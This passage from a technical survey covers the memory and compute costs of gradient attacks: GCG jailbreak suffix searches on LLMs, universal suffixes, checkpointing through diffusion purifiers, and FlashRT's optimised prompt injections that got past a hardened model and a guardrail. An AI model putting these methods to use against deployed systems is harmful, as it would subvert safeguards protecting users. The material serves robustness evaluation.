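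Testing many candidates at once is much faster, however. On an 80 GB H100 GPU with Llama 3 as the target, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports 1.2 seconds for testing 512 candidates and 0.1 seconds for the gradient. That is 2.3 milliseconds per candidate. The gradient therefore takes as long as about 43 candidates, although it needs only as many FLOPs as two or three forward passes. Caching explains part of the gap, since the software processes the text before the altered tokens once and reuses the result for every candidate. The rest probably comes from batching, because a single short text leaves much of the GPU idle.

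Some researchers have reduced the number of candidates when they ran short of memory. Geisler and colleagues ran GCG with 256 candidates on the chatbot Vicuna and 160 on the Falcon models because their card had only 40 GB of memory. Falcon's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens is twice Vicuna's, so each candidate's table of logits is twice as large, which may be why fewer fit. They could have tested 512 candidates on the same card in several rounds, but each iteration would have taken longer. Reducing the number of candidates changes the attack itself, because each iteration takes less compute but is less likely to find a good swap.

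### The 1,000 GB in MARAGE

*MARAGE* estimates that GCG needs more than 1,000 GB of memory with 512 candidates and targets above 300 words. Hu and colleagues had one 80 GB GPU, so they measured memory use up to that limit, found that it grew roughly linearly with target length, and extrapolated.

Nearly all of the 1,000 GB comes from testing the 512 candidates together. The weights of Llama 3 8B take 16 GB, which leaves about 1.9 GB per candidate for a 300-word target, or about 400 tokens. The documents in the team's experiments averaged 830 tokens, about twice as long, so a typical candidate should need about 4 GB. At that rate, 16 candidates and the weights would just fill an 80 GB card, which agrees well with the team's statement that 8 to 16 candidates fit, depending on the model.

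Testing candidates in smaller groups cannot reduce memory use below what the gradient computation needs. The paper's own attack gives a rough estimate of that amount. It keeps a list of numbers for each position, finds the real tokens closest to them, computes a gradient at those tokens and uses it to update the numbers. It tests no candidates, but it runs a backward pass much like GCG's and needs about 48 GB for targets of around 600 words. GCG should therefore need roughly the same amount of memory if it tests its candidates a few at a time, which would be about 95% less than the 1,000 GB.

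They would not reduce the computation, which is the more serious obstacle. Each text contains the document twice, once as the material to steal and once as the target, so it is about 1,700 tokens long. Testing 512 candidates on one such text takes about 14 quadrillion FLOPs. The team optimised for 50 documents together, so each iteration takes about 700 quadrillion FLOPs. At 400 trillion FLOPs per second, a realistic rate for their GPU, one iteration would take about half an hour and a few hundred iterations about a week. Caching the unchanging part of the text could cut this by up to half.

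Hu and colleagues instead reduced GCG to 16 candidates per iteration, citing the computation needed for the forward passes. On the hardest of their four document sets, this version made Llama 3 reproduce 4.8% of the documents exactly, compared with 79.6% for their own attack. The comparison shows which attack works better on one GPU in a reasonable time, but how well GCG would do with all 512 candidates remains unknown.

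### One alteration for many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single alteration that works on many inputs. For images, *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) defines it as the pattern δ that minimises the average loss L(f(x + δ), t) over a dataset of images x, where f is the classifier and t is the label the attacker wants. Each PGD step uses the average gradient over a batch of images. A pattern optimised on a small part of the dataset usually works on the rest, so the attacker doesn't need all of it.

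Zou and colleagues extended GCG in the same way, to find one piece of text that makes a model comply with many requests. The attacker computes a gradient for each request, adds the gradients and uses the total to choose the shortlists. Each candidate's score is the sum of its losses over all requests. With 25 requests and 512 candidates, one iteration takes 25 backward passes and 12,800 forward passes on candidates. Memory use need not grow with the number of requests, because the attacker can process them one at a time.

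Before adding the gradients, Zou and colleagues clip each one to a length of at most 1, so that no single request dominates. Suppose one request gives the gradient (10, 0) and another gives (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum, (9.4, 0.8), is almost entirely the first request's gradient. Clipping shortens the first to (1, 0) and leaves the second unchanged, so the sum becomes (0.4, 0.8). The attacker can still compute the terms of this sum one by one, although it is no longer the gradient of the total loss.

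They also found it better to start with one request and add another each time the text worked on all the earlier ones. The early iterations then need fewer passes. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) instead optimises for all the requests from the start and describes this as a way to save computation, presumably because the attack then needs fewer iterations. Since requests differ in length, its software sorts the candidates by length before grouping them, so each group needs fewer filler tokens to make its texts equally long.

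Text optimised for 25 requests worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama 2. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the same sum over prompts to find text that steers a model's behaviour.

The number of inputs in the sum affects the quality of the alteration, while the number in each micro-batch affects only memory and speed. In *MARAGE*, raising the number of documents from 5 to 50 increased the share of new documents the model reproduced exactly from 42% to 88%. But *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) found that while small batches of images give unstable gradients, very large ones produce patterns that work less well on new images. An attacker short of memory should therefore choose the batch size that gives the best alteration and split it into micro-batches, because using a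 smaller batch can weaken the attack.

### Several models and several tokenizers

Attackers often optimise one input against several models, hoping it will also work on a model they cannot access. Each model's weights take up additional memory. *VisInject* (2026), which optimises one image against several models that take both images and text, lists about 11 GB for two models, 15 GB for three and 19 GB for four. At two bytes per parameter, using the model sizes given in their names, the weights would take 11, 14 and 18 GB, so they account for nearly all of this memory.

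The loss is a sum over models too, so an attacker can load one model at a time. Moving 14 GB of weights onto a GPU takes about half a second at 25 GB per second, a typical rate. Loading adds little to a universal GCG iteration with 12,800 forward passes, which would take about 30 seconds at the speed reported for Llama 3. But it would make a PGD attack several times slower if each gradient takes only 0.1 seconds.

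A harder problem arises when the models divide text into tokens differently. GCG's gradient is a table with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary entry. If two models share a tokenizer, their tables have the same shape and matching entries refer to the same token and position, so the attacker can add the tables. Zou and colleagues combined two sizes of Vicuna this way, and in one run also included two Guanaco models. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) likewise limits its multi-model version to models with a shared tokenizer.

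The tables don't match when the models use different tokenizers. According to *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Qwen has 151,643. About 60% of Llama 2's tokens are also in Qwen's vocabulary, but only 11% of Qwen's are in Llama 2's. The same text may also be 20 tokens for one model and 17 for the other, so the rows don't correspond either. Only the gradient step has this problem, because the attacker can test a candidate by passing the text to each model's own tokenizer and adding up the losses.

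*InjecMEM* (2026) handles the mismatch by storing the attack as plain text. At each step it picks one model as the anchor, converts the other models' gradients into the anchor's vocabulary and averages them. The converted gradient is an estimate, but the method still checks the result with forward passes.

*MARAGE* avoids the vocabulary by adding gradients with respect to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the models. These gradients have the same shape because all its models use lists of 4,096 numbers. But there is no reason for the 17th number, say, to represent the same thing in models trained separately, and Zou and colleagues warn that attacks of this kind can't simply add gradients across models. Hu and colleagues report that joint optimisation still improved their results on other models. Part of the gain may come from having more attempts, since their method converts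 the shared numbers into a separate text for each model it optimises on. With three models, this produces three texts, and they counted a document as extracted if any of the three worked.

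## Exact gradients by recomputation, and the case of diffusion purification

An attacker who processes inputs one at a time still needs memory for the weights and for one input's activations. Checkpointing reduces the memory for activations by storing only a few of them and recomputing the rest when they are needed, which doesn't change the gradient. Attackers can also reduce the memory each GPU needs for weights by spreading the model over several GPUs or loading it one layer at a time. Researchers who test defences have the same options, but they have often used approximate gradients instead. This made diffusion purification, a kind of defence for image classifiers, look much stronger than it was.

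### How checkpointing works

During the forward pass, the software stores only the input of each layer, called a checkpoint, and discards the layer's other activations. The backward pass begins with the last layer. The software reruns this layer from its checkpoint, this time keeping all the activations, and then backpropagates through the layer to get the gradient with respect to its input. It then discards the activations and repeats the procedure for the preceding layer.

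In the earlier example network, the backward pass needs a = 6, the product of x = 2 and the weight 3. Software that has kept only x can recompute a by multiplying 2 by 3 again, and the derivative is still 18. The recomputed values match the originals apart from rounding, so the gradient does too. If a layer uses random numbers, the software has to store them or generate the same ones again.

In the 7-billion-parameter model with a text of 32,768 tokens, each layer stores 2.7 GB of activations with FlashAttention, or 86 GB across all 32 layers. With checkpointing, the attack stores each layer's input, which takes 0.27 GB, or 8.6 GB for all 32. Holding the full activations of one layer at a time brings the total to about 11 GB. Adding 14 GB of weights, the attack needs about 25 GB and fits on a 40 GB card. It would need 100 GB without checkpointing.

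The attacker could also keep only every second or every fourth layer's input. That leaves fewer checkpoints to store, but the software must then recompute and hold the activations of two or four layers at a time. In this model, a checkpoint every second layer would reduce the total from 11 GB to 9.7 GB, while one every fourth layer would raise it to 12.9 GB. Wider spacing helps more when a step stores little besides its input. For a chain of n steps that each store only as much as one checkpoint, the best spacing is about √n steps, so a chain of 100 steps needs about as much memory as 20 checkpoints.

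### What the extra forward pass costs

Checkpointing adds about one forward pass to each gradient. In training, this raises the computation from the equivalent of three forward passes to four. Ahmed and Oyallon (2026), in *Know What You Need*, estimate the extra computation at up to 33%. Korthikanti and colleagues found that it made their training runs take 30 to 40% longer.

The second forward pass adds proportionally more compute in an attack with frozen weights, because the backward pass needs less. The increase is about 50% for a short prompt and about 42% for the 32,768-token text.

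Recomputing only some activations can save much of this time. Korthikanti and colleagues recomputed just the attention scores and the steps around them, which need a lot of memory to store but few FLOPs to recompute. Combined with a better way of dividing activations among GPUs, this cut activation memory to a fifth and removed over 90% of the time that full recomputation added. An attacker who uses FlashAttention already has most of the benefit, since its kernel recomputes the scores. The remaining activations are mostly the outputs of linear layers, which Ahmed and Oyallon describe as computationally intensive to recompute.

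Some networks need no checkpoints, because the software can compute each layer's input from its output. This is little help to attackers, who cannot change the target's design.

### Spreading or streaming the weights

In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes that part of the layer. Korthikanti and colleagues found that with t GPUs, this also divides the memory for most activations by t, but every GPU still keeps a full copy of the rest. In training, the copied activations take up 10sbh of the 34sbh bytes that each layer stores, excluding attention scores. They then split these activations too, giving each GPU a different stretch of the text, which cut the memory for all activations by a factor of t. The GPUs exchange results several times in every layer, so the method works well only over fast links, usually inside one server. A model with 70 billion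 parameters has 140 GB of weights, or 17.5 GB per GPU when split across eight.

An attacker with only one GPU can keep the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and load each layer as needed. Ahmed and Oyallon warn that repeated transfers can make this kind of offloading inefficient. The inefficiency depends on how much computation the GPU does with each layer it loads. With checkpointing, a gradient requires loading the whole model twice, once for the forward pass and once for the recomputation and backward pass together. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two loads total 28 GB and take about 1.1 seconds at 25 GB per second.

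On an A100 GPU at full speed, the computation for a 100-token prompt takes about 0.01 seconds, so the GPU would spend nearly all its time waiting for weights to load. For the 32,768-token text, the computation takes at least 8 seconds, and the GPU can load the next layer while it works on the current one, so streaming adds almost no time. The GPU needs room for only two layers' weights, about 0.8 GB, and the whole attack fits in about 12 GB.

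GCG on a 70-billion-parameter model is a harder test. Each iteration would load the 140 GB of weights three times, which takes about 17 seconds in total. The first two loads are for the gradient. The candidates need only one, because each layer can process all 512 of them before the GPU loads the next layer. For texts of 100 tokens, the candidates take about 23 seconds of computation at full speed, and the third load can happen during that time. An iteration would therefore take a little over half a minute, and 500 iterations about five hours. So someone with one large GPU and enough ordinary memory can compute exact gradients for a model far too big for the GPU.

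### Why purification needs so much memory

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. Diffusion purification uses one to clean an image before a classifier sees it. The defence first adds random noise to the image x:

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the defence adds more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise a little at a time, and the classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to drown out the adversarial pattern. With a common noise schedule, the noise added over 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.32 when pixels range from −1 to 1. An attack that can change each pixel by 8/255 on a 0 to 1 scale can change it by only 0.06 on the −1 to 1 scale.

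The best-known version of diffusion purification is DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it uses 100 denoising steps. A white-box attacker must compute a gradient through all of them, and each step is a full pass through the diffusion model. If the software stores every activation, memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps.

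*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2 GB model for images of 256 by 256 pixels needs up to 25 GB after five denoising steps. Each step therefore adds between 4 and 5 GB, so 100 steps would need more than 400 GB. With a checkpoint before each step, the same model should need about 7 GB for any number of steps, plus a little for the stored images.

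### Skipping the purifier in the backward pass

Many early evaluations avoided the problem by leaving the purifier out of the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in 2018 for defences that have no useful gradient. The forward pass runs the real defence, but the backward pass replaces it with a function that is easy to differentiate. For purification, evaluators usually choose the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because a purified image looks much like the original. They compute the classifier's gradient at the purified image and apply it directly to the input, so they don't need to store the purifier's activations.

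The approximation can point the attack in a poor direction. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the purifier returns 0.1a and b. If the classifier's gradient at the purified image is (3, 1), the true gradient with respect to the input is (0.3, 1). BPDA uses (3, 1), so an attacker with a limit on the total size of the change would put most of the change into a, and the purifier would remove 90% of that. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the loss by 0.60, while a step along the true gradient raises it by 1.04. Real purifiers also mix pixels, so BPDA can get the sign of a pixel's derivative wrong.

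Robust accuracy is the share of images that the defended classifier still labels correctly after an attack. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.5% under BPDA when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. Its accuracy without an attack is about 90%, so BPDA did little damage.

### The adjoint method

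DiffPure's own evaluation used a more careful approach, the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process governed by a differential equation with random noise. The gradient follows a related equation, and a numerical solver can run both equations backwards from the purified image. The solver reconstructs the intermediate images as it goes, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

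This gives the exact gradient in theory, but Lee and Kim point out that in practice the result depends on how well the solver works. If the solver's reconstructed images drift away from the ones the defence produced, it computes the gradient at the wrong points. Checkpointing avoids this because it starts each step from a stored image.

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 with a standard classifier, WideResNet-28-10. The best defences without diffusion purification had reached roughly 65% with the same classifier. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Nie and colleagues reported 40.9% with a ResNet-50 classifier and a limit of 4/255.

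### A shorter version of the defence

Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes the exact gradient of this shorter process by ordinary backpropagation and uses it to approximate the gradient of the full defence. If 5 steps replace 100, the activations take a twentieth of the memory.

They compared surrogate gradients with adjoint gradients using PGD, averaging the gradient at each step over 20 random runs of the defence. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients. The robust accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion defence, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under the surrogate attack.

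Lee and Kim found the same problem in defences that don't use diffusion. SODEF, which is based on a differential equation, appeared to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8% when they attacked it with adjoint gradients. Direct backpropagation reduced the accuracy to 49.3%, which is 4.4 points lower than without SODEF. The robust accuracy of DISCO, which uses a network to restore images, fell from 47.2% under BPDA to zero under direct backpropagation.

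### Checkpointing the purifier

The gradient through a purifier is easy to compute in pieces, because each denoising step takes one image and produces another. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) stores these images during the forward pass and recomputes one segment at a time during the backward pass. With 16 CIFAR-10 images on a 48 GB GPU, storing all the activations became impossible before 30 steps, while *DiffAttack*'s memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps.

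They also added a term to the loss that pushes the images produced during denoising away from the corresponding images produced while adding noise. A chain of denoising steps contains thousands of layers, and they were concerned that gradients would shrink towards zero or grow out of control during backpropagation. The added term gives the attack a signal at intermediate steps as well as at the classifier. They reported 46.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and 28.1% on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

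In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure using ordinary checkpointing and the classifier's loss alone. With 200 PGD steps and 20 random samples per step, the attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.8%. Doubling the samples to 40 gave 45.6%, and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.2%, so more computation of this kind no longer made the attack stronger. Even before either increase, the attack ran the diffusion model 400,000 times per image (200 PGD steps × 20 samples × 100 denoising steps).

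*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) presents a similar attack. It saves each step's intermediate image and random noise in ordinary memory. During the backward pass, it loads one image, repeats the step with the same noise, computes the gradient and moves to the previous step. For 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, the saved images and noise take about 2.5 MB at four bytes per number. On purifiers with few enough steps to run both methods, the gradients matched those from ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

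With 100 PGD steps and 20 samples per step, MEFA reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 41.8% on 510 CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy to 22% for ResNet-50 and 34% for a larger classifier, but these figures could be off by several points because they come from only 100 images. The CIFAR-10 experiments ran on workstations with three 12 GB GPUs each, so evaluators can run the exact attack without large GPUs, though one experiment on DiffPure took nine days.

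Du and colleagues dispute that DiffAttack computes exact gradients. The two papers give the same rule for passing the gradient from one denoising step to the one before. But according to Du and colleagues, DiffAttack's code uses the adjoint method for DiffPure and an approximation for the other main type of diffusion defence. Because of the added loss term, the attack also follows a different gradient from that of the classifier's loss. MEFA was stronger without this term, which suggests that vanishing gradients were not the main obstacle.

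### How much of the robustness was real

The evaluations below all test DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of at most 8/255 per pixel. Their classifiers, images and scoring vary somewhat, so differences of a few points between results mean little.

| Evaluation | Gradient through the purifier | Memory as denoising steps increase | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | Skipped (BPDA) | Constant | 81.5% |
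| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | Constant | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | Constant | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | Depends on the surrogate's steps | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | Segment by segment, with an added loss | Almost constant | 46.9% |
| Huanran Chen and colleagues | Checkpointing, with a shorter attack | Almost constant | 53.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Checkpointing | Almost constant | 45.8% |
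| Du and colleagues | Checkpointing | Almost constant | 41.8% |

Poor gradients account for most of the false robustness. When Lee and Kim changed only the gradient, from adjoint to surrogate, robust accuracy fell by 27.5 points. Running too short an attack has a smaller effect. Huanran Chen and colleagues had exact gradients in 2023, but Li and colleagues argue that Chen's evaluation used too few attack steps or random samples. The gap between 53.5% and 45.8% suggests that this overstated robust accuracy by about 8 points, although the two evaluations may differ in other ways.

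The type of attack also mattered. Nie and colleagues had used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that Lee and Kim consider a poor fit for defences that behave randomly. With surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.6%, while PGD reduced it to 46.8%. With adjoint gradients, PGD did no better than AutoAttack. Correcting only the gradient or only the attack would have left much of the overestimate of robustness, so the effects of the two corrections cannot be added up.

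Memory limits explain why evaluators looked for substitutes, but a weak evaluation was avoidable. Tianqi Chen and colleagues had described checkpointing for neural networks in 2016, six years before DiffPure. Du and colleagues measured it as faster than the adjoint method on the same hardware, at 18 minutes per image compared with 23. They estimated that larger batches would help the adjoint method only slightly.

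Lee and Kim's surrogate took about 4 minutes per image in the same tests, so it is reasonable to use when time is short. Robust accuracy under the surrogate was 50.6%, around 9 points higher than with exact gradients. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two runs also differed in accuracy on unaltered images (87% and 93%).

### Scoring a defence that behaves randomly

DiffPure adds new noise each time it runs, so it may label the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Du and colleagues repeated one attack three times on 60 images. When they purified each final image once, the measured robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3%. When they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications, it ranged from 55.0% to 58.3%.

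Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. Some evaluations check the image after every attack step and count the attack as successful if the defence mislabels the image even once. Suppose the defence mislabels an image 5% of the time. Over 100 checks, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, even if the attack has no effect.

Du and colleagues saved the images that DiffAttack produced and retested them. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 55.5% with one purification per image and 61.6% with the average of 50, compared with the 46.9% that Kang and colleagues had reported. By this measure, DiffAttack is considerably weaker than the simple surrogate. The adjoint attack lowered accuracy only from 93.3% to 91.7%. That estimate is rough, because Du and colleagues report using 100 images for the test but the percentages fit a sample of 60.

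The right way to score the defence depends on how it would be used. If an attacker can submit the same image many times and needs to succeed only once, a single mistake matters. If the system averages many purifications, the attacker has to change the average, but each extra run takes the defender more time. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured 3.9 seconds for DiffPure to purify one CIFAR-10 image on an A100. Fifty purifications run one after another would take more than three minutes.

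### When the exact gradient is no help

An older type of purifier uses an energy-based model, a network U that gives low values to realistic images. The defence moves the image towards lower values in many small steps, adding a little noise each time:

x_{k+1} = x_k − (η²/2) ∇U(x_k) + η z_k

Here η is the step size and z_k is random noise. One such defence takes 1,500 steps. On a 16 GB GPU, ordinary backpropagation for a single image ran out of memory after 150 steps. MEFA completed all 1,500 with constant memory, and took about twice as long per step as ordinary backpropagation.

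Even with enough memory, computing the exact gradient of the original defence gains nothing over BPDA. The derivative of one step is I − (η²/2)∇²U, where I is the identity and ∇²U is the matrix of second derivatives of U. The original defence used a piecewise-linear network, so ∇²U is zero almost everywhere. The exact derivative of every step is then the identity, which makes a full-gradient attack the same as BPDA.

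Du and colleagues therefore trained a version of the defence with smooth functions, whose second derivatives are not zero. Its robust accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under MEFA. Du and colleagues measured 53.5% for the original version. The 6.1% figure applies only to the retrained defence. The original could be stronger, or simply harder to attack with its own gradients.

Yang and colleagues raise another objection to relying on full gradients. They study how people can alter their own photographs so that others can't use them to train image generators, even after purification. They cite earlier researchers who tried to compute the full gradient through a shortened purifier and reported that this was ineffective. In their own tests, the random noise changed the purified images far more than the adversarial alteration did. They instead attacked the diffusion model one step at a time,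 which needs little memory but doesn't follow the gradient of the whole process.

### What protection remains

Under exact attacks, DiffPure still labels more than 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while an undefended classifier usually gets almost none right. DiffPure does better when the limit applies to the total size of the change rather than to each pixel. With a total limit of 0.5, Du and colleagues measured 77.7% robust accuracy under exact attacks, compared with 89.8% under BPDA.

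The length of the denoising chain, which made the attack so demanding, seems to add little robustness. Li and colleagues varied the number of steps using DDIM, which adds no new noise during denoising. Robust accuracy was 41.2% with 100 steps, 42.2% with 5 and 41.4% with 1. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 93.5% to 91.8%. They conclude that defenders should not expect to gain robustness by adding steps to make attacks harder. With five steps, their attack needs about as much compute as AutoAttack.

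The amount of noise matters more. When Li and colleagues increased it from 100 steps' worth to 150 and kept five denoising steps, robust accuracy rose from 42.2% to 49.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.4% to 87.9%, because the noise also hides details the classifier needs.

Li and colleagues proposed their own defence, which trains the diffusion model on images that contain adversarial patterns. The model learns to remove the patterns together with the noise, whereas DiffPure relies on the noise to hide them. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure, with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

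Sun and colleagues choose the amount of noise separately for each image. They use a network to estimate how far the image is from normal data, and add less noise to images that look clean. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 89.7% to 93.3%, but robust accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 48.6%, which is within the margin of error. Robust accuracy rose more on ImageNet, from 30.3% to 33.7%.

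The strongest defence in their comparison was Lee and Kim's, which purifies the image several times with gradually changing amounts of noise. It reached 56.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.5% on ImageNet, and Sun and colleagues' method added less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and one point on ImageNet. They attacked all these defences with surrogate gradients, and used only 20 PGD steps on ImageNet, so the true figures are probably lower. If exact gradients lowered the robust accuracy of Lee and Kim's defence on CIFAR-10 by 9 points, as they did for DiffPure, it would fall to about 47%.

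## Approximate gradients

A rough estimate of the gradient can often give an attack a direction that improves its loss, using less memory or computation than the exact gradient. The skipped-step gradients for diffusion purification are one example, but they made a defence look far stronger than it was. Rough gradients have worked better in token searches such as GCG, which test every proposed change with a forward pass before accepting it.

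### How accurate a gradient has to be

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested how much of the gradient a one-step attack on an image classifier needs. The attack used the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the input values and random signs for the rest, and it still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. If the derivatives are equal in size, the 40% that are wrong cancel the effect of an equal number of correct signs, and the step changes the loss by 20% as much as one using the exact gradient. With purely random signs, the change is typically about 0.3% as much for a 224-by-224 image.

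Large derivatives matter more than small ones. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) found that correct signs for the largest 30% of derivatives were enough to fool classifiers on about 70% of images in each of three datasets.

For a small step of fixed length, progress is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, so an estimate with a cosine of 0.4 gives 40% of the progress that the true gradient would.

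The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average and the true gradient, and its variance measures how widely it scatters around that average. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1) and an estimator randomly adds 4 or −4 to each number. It returns (7, 5), (7, −3), (−1, 5) or (−1, −3) with equal probability. These average to (3, 1), so the estimator has no bias, although its variance is large. If the loss is linear, an attacker who moves the input by −0.01 times the estimate lowers the loss by 0.26, 0.18 or 0.02 in the first three cases and raises it by 0.06 in the last. The average fall is 0.10, the same as with the exact gradient.

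However, the noisy steps are longer on average, and most attacks limit step size. If all steps have the same length, a step along the noisy estimate makes about 31% as much progress as one along the exact gradient, so the attacker needs roughly three times as many steps.

Averaging several estimates reduces their variance but not their bias. If the gradient is (3, 1), an attacker whose estimator always returns (−1, 3) makes no progress however often they use it, because that direction is perpendicular to the gradient. Other biases do little harm. With an estimator that always returns (3, 0), the attacker still makes 95% of the possible progress.

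Even an exact gradient is only a rough guide in GCG. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that GCG's ranking conflates how well a swap aligns with the gradient with how far it moves the token's embedding. A distant token can therefore rank highly even if it lies in a poor direction. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), GCG compensates for such errors by testing many candidates.

### Computing the gradient on part of a document

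Wang and colleagues designed FlashRT for attacks inside long documents. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in a text that the model will read, such as a web page. In a knowledge corruption attack, the attacker plants a false fact. The planted text has a fixed part, which carries the instruction or false fact, and the attack optimises 30 tokens on each side of it.

FlashRT approximates both the forward passes, which take most of nanoGCG's time, and the backward pass, which sets its peak memory.

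To approximate the gradient, FlashRT splits the document into 50-token segments, keeps a random 20% of them, and runs a forward and backward pass on the shortened text. It always keeps the planted text, the user's question and the target reply. The gradient is noisy because it depends on which segments were kept. It is probably also biased, because the planted text has more influence when there is less other text. If 100 candidates in a row fail to lower the loss, FlashRT draws new segments and computes a new gradient.

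For a context of 32,000 tokens, peak memory fell from 264.1 GB to 65.7 GB. The weights of the 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 GB of each figure. The rest fell from 248 GB to 50 GB, to almost exactly a fifth of its original size, which matches the share of the document used for the gradient.

To test a candidate, FlashRT uses the whole document but recomputes only part of it. Like nanoGCG, it reuses the results for the text before the planted part. The results for everything after the planted text change slightly, but FlashRT recomputes only the 20% of that text that receives the most attention from the target reply, along with the planted text, the question and the reply. It uses the old keys and values for the remaining tokens. Whenever it accepts a candidate, it runs a full pass over the text so that errors from the old keys and values don't build up.

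Choosing tokens by attention works because swapping a token barely changes which parts of the document get the most attention. On one dataset, 96.2% of the tokens in the top fifth by attention stayed there after a swap. Attacks that chose tokens by attention took 489 seconds on average, compared with 716 for attacks that chose them at random.

Wang and colleagues tested FlashRT on 50 examples from each of six datasets. Three are for prompt injection in long documents, and three are for knowledge corruption with 100 retrieved texts per question. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on two of the prompt injection datasets, MuSiQue and NarrativeQA, whose documents average about 11,000 and 18,000 words. "Improved nanoGCG" adds random restarts and adjusts how many tokens it swaps at a time.

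| Method | MuSiQue: success | Memory | Time | NarrativeQA: success | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context clipping | 54% | 41.1 GB | 251 s | 64% | 61.4 GB | 477 s |
| nanoGCG | 80% | 89.7 GB | 3,201 s | 88% | 164.8 GB | 2,737 s |
| Improved nanoGCG | 94% | 91.9 GB | 4,210 s | 98% | 168.7 GB | 2,695 s |
| FlashRT | 94% | 41.6 GB | 959 s | 98% | 53.7 GB | 1,040 s |

FlashRT had the same success rate as improved nanoGCG on all six datasets, while running 2.2 to 4.4 times faster and using a third to a half of the memory. The restarts and other search improvements therefore probably explain why FlashRT succeeds more often than plain nanoGCG.

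Results were similar on other models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Against Llama 3.1 70B, nanoGCG did not fit on four 96 GB GPUs, while FlashRT needed 205 GB and succeeded in 90% of cases. The team also attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, with contexts cut to 16,000 tokens. Hand-written injections worked in at most 6% of cases on each of three datasets, while FlashRT's success rates were 72%, 88% and 96%. Someone with only enough compute for the hand-written attacks would therefore have thought the defence nearly perfect.

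Checkpointing would also cut nanoGCG's memory use, so an attacker limited only by memory doesn't need an approximate gradient. The time savings from approximation are harder to get any other way. They are smaller when the planted text is near the end of the document, because there is little text after it to skip. Wang and colleagues add that jailbreak prompts are usually short enough for existing methods to be efficient.

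### Why candidate losses need more accuracy

Context clipping, the weakest method in the table, runs the entire attack on a random 20% of the document's sentences and then puts the result into the full document. It computes gradients on about as much text as FlashRT does. The main difference is that it also tests candidates on the shortened text, and Wang and colleagues attribute its low success rate to the resulting errors in the loss. FlashRT also draws new segments during the search, which may explain some of the gap in success rate.

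A bad gradient fills the shortlists with poor swaps, but the attacker rejects them after measuring their loss with forward passes, and loses only time. Errors in the measured loss do more damage because the search favors candidates whose loss is underestimated. Suppose none of 512 candidates is better than the current text, and each measured loss has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest measurement will typically be about 0.3 below the true value, so the attacker will accept that candidate as an improvement, and may do the same in the next iteration.

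In another experiment, the team attacked Llama 3.1 8B together with a guardrail, a small separate model that screens the input for injections. Because the two models have different tokenizers, the team left the guardrail's output out of the gradient and used it only when testing candidates. The attack still got past both models in 74% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The losses can be approximate too. On one of the knowledge corruption datasets, the attack was fastest when it recomputed only about 5% of the later text. Recomputing more made the losses more accurate and reduced the number of passes needed, but each pass took longer. For the gradient, keeping about 20% of the document worked best. With 5%, the gradients were so poor that the search needed more passes.

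### Predicting the gradient from hidden states

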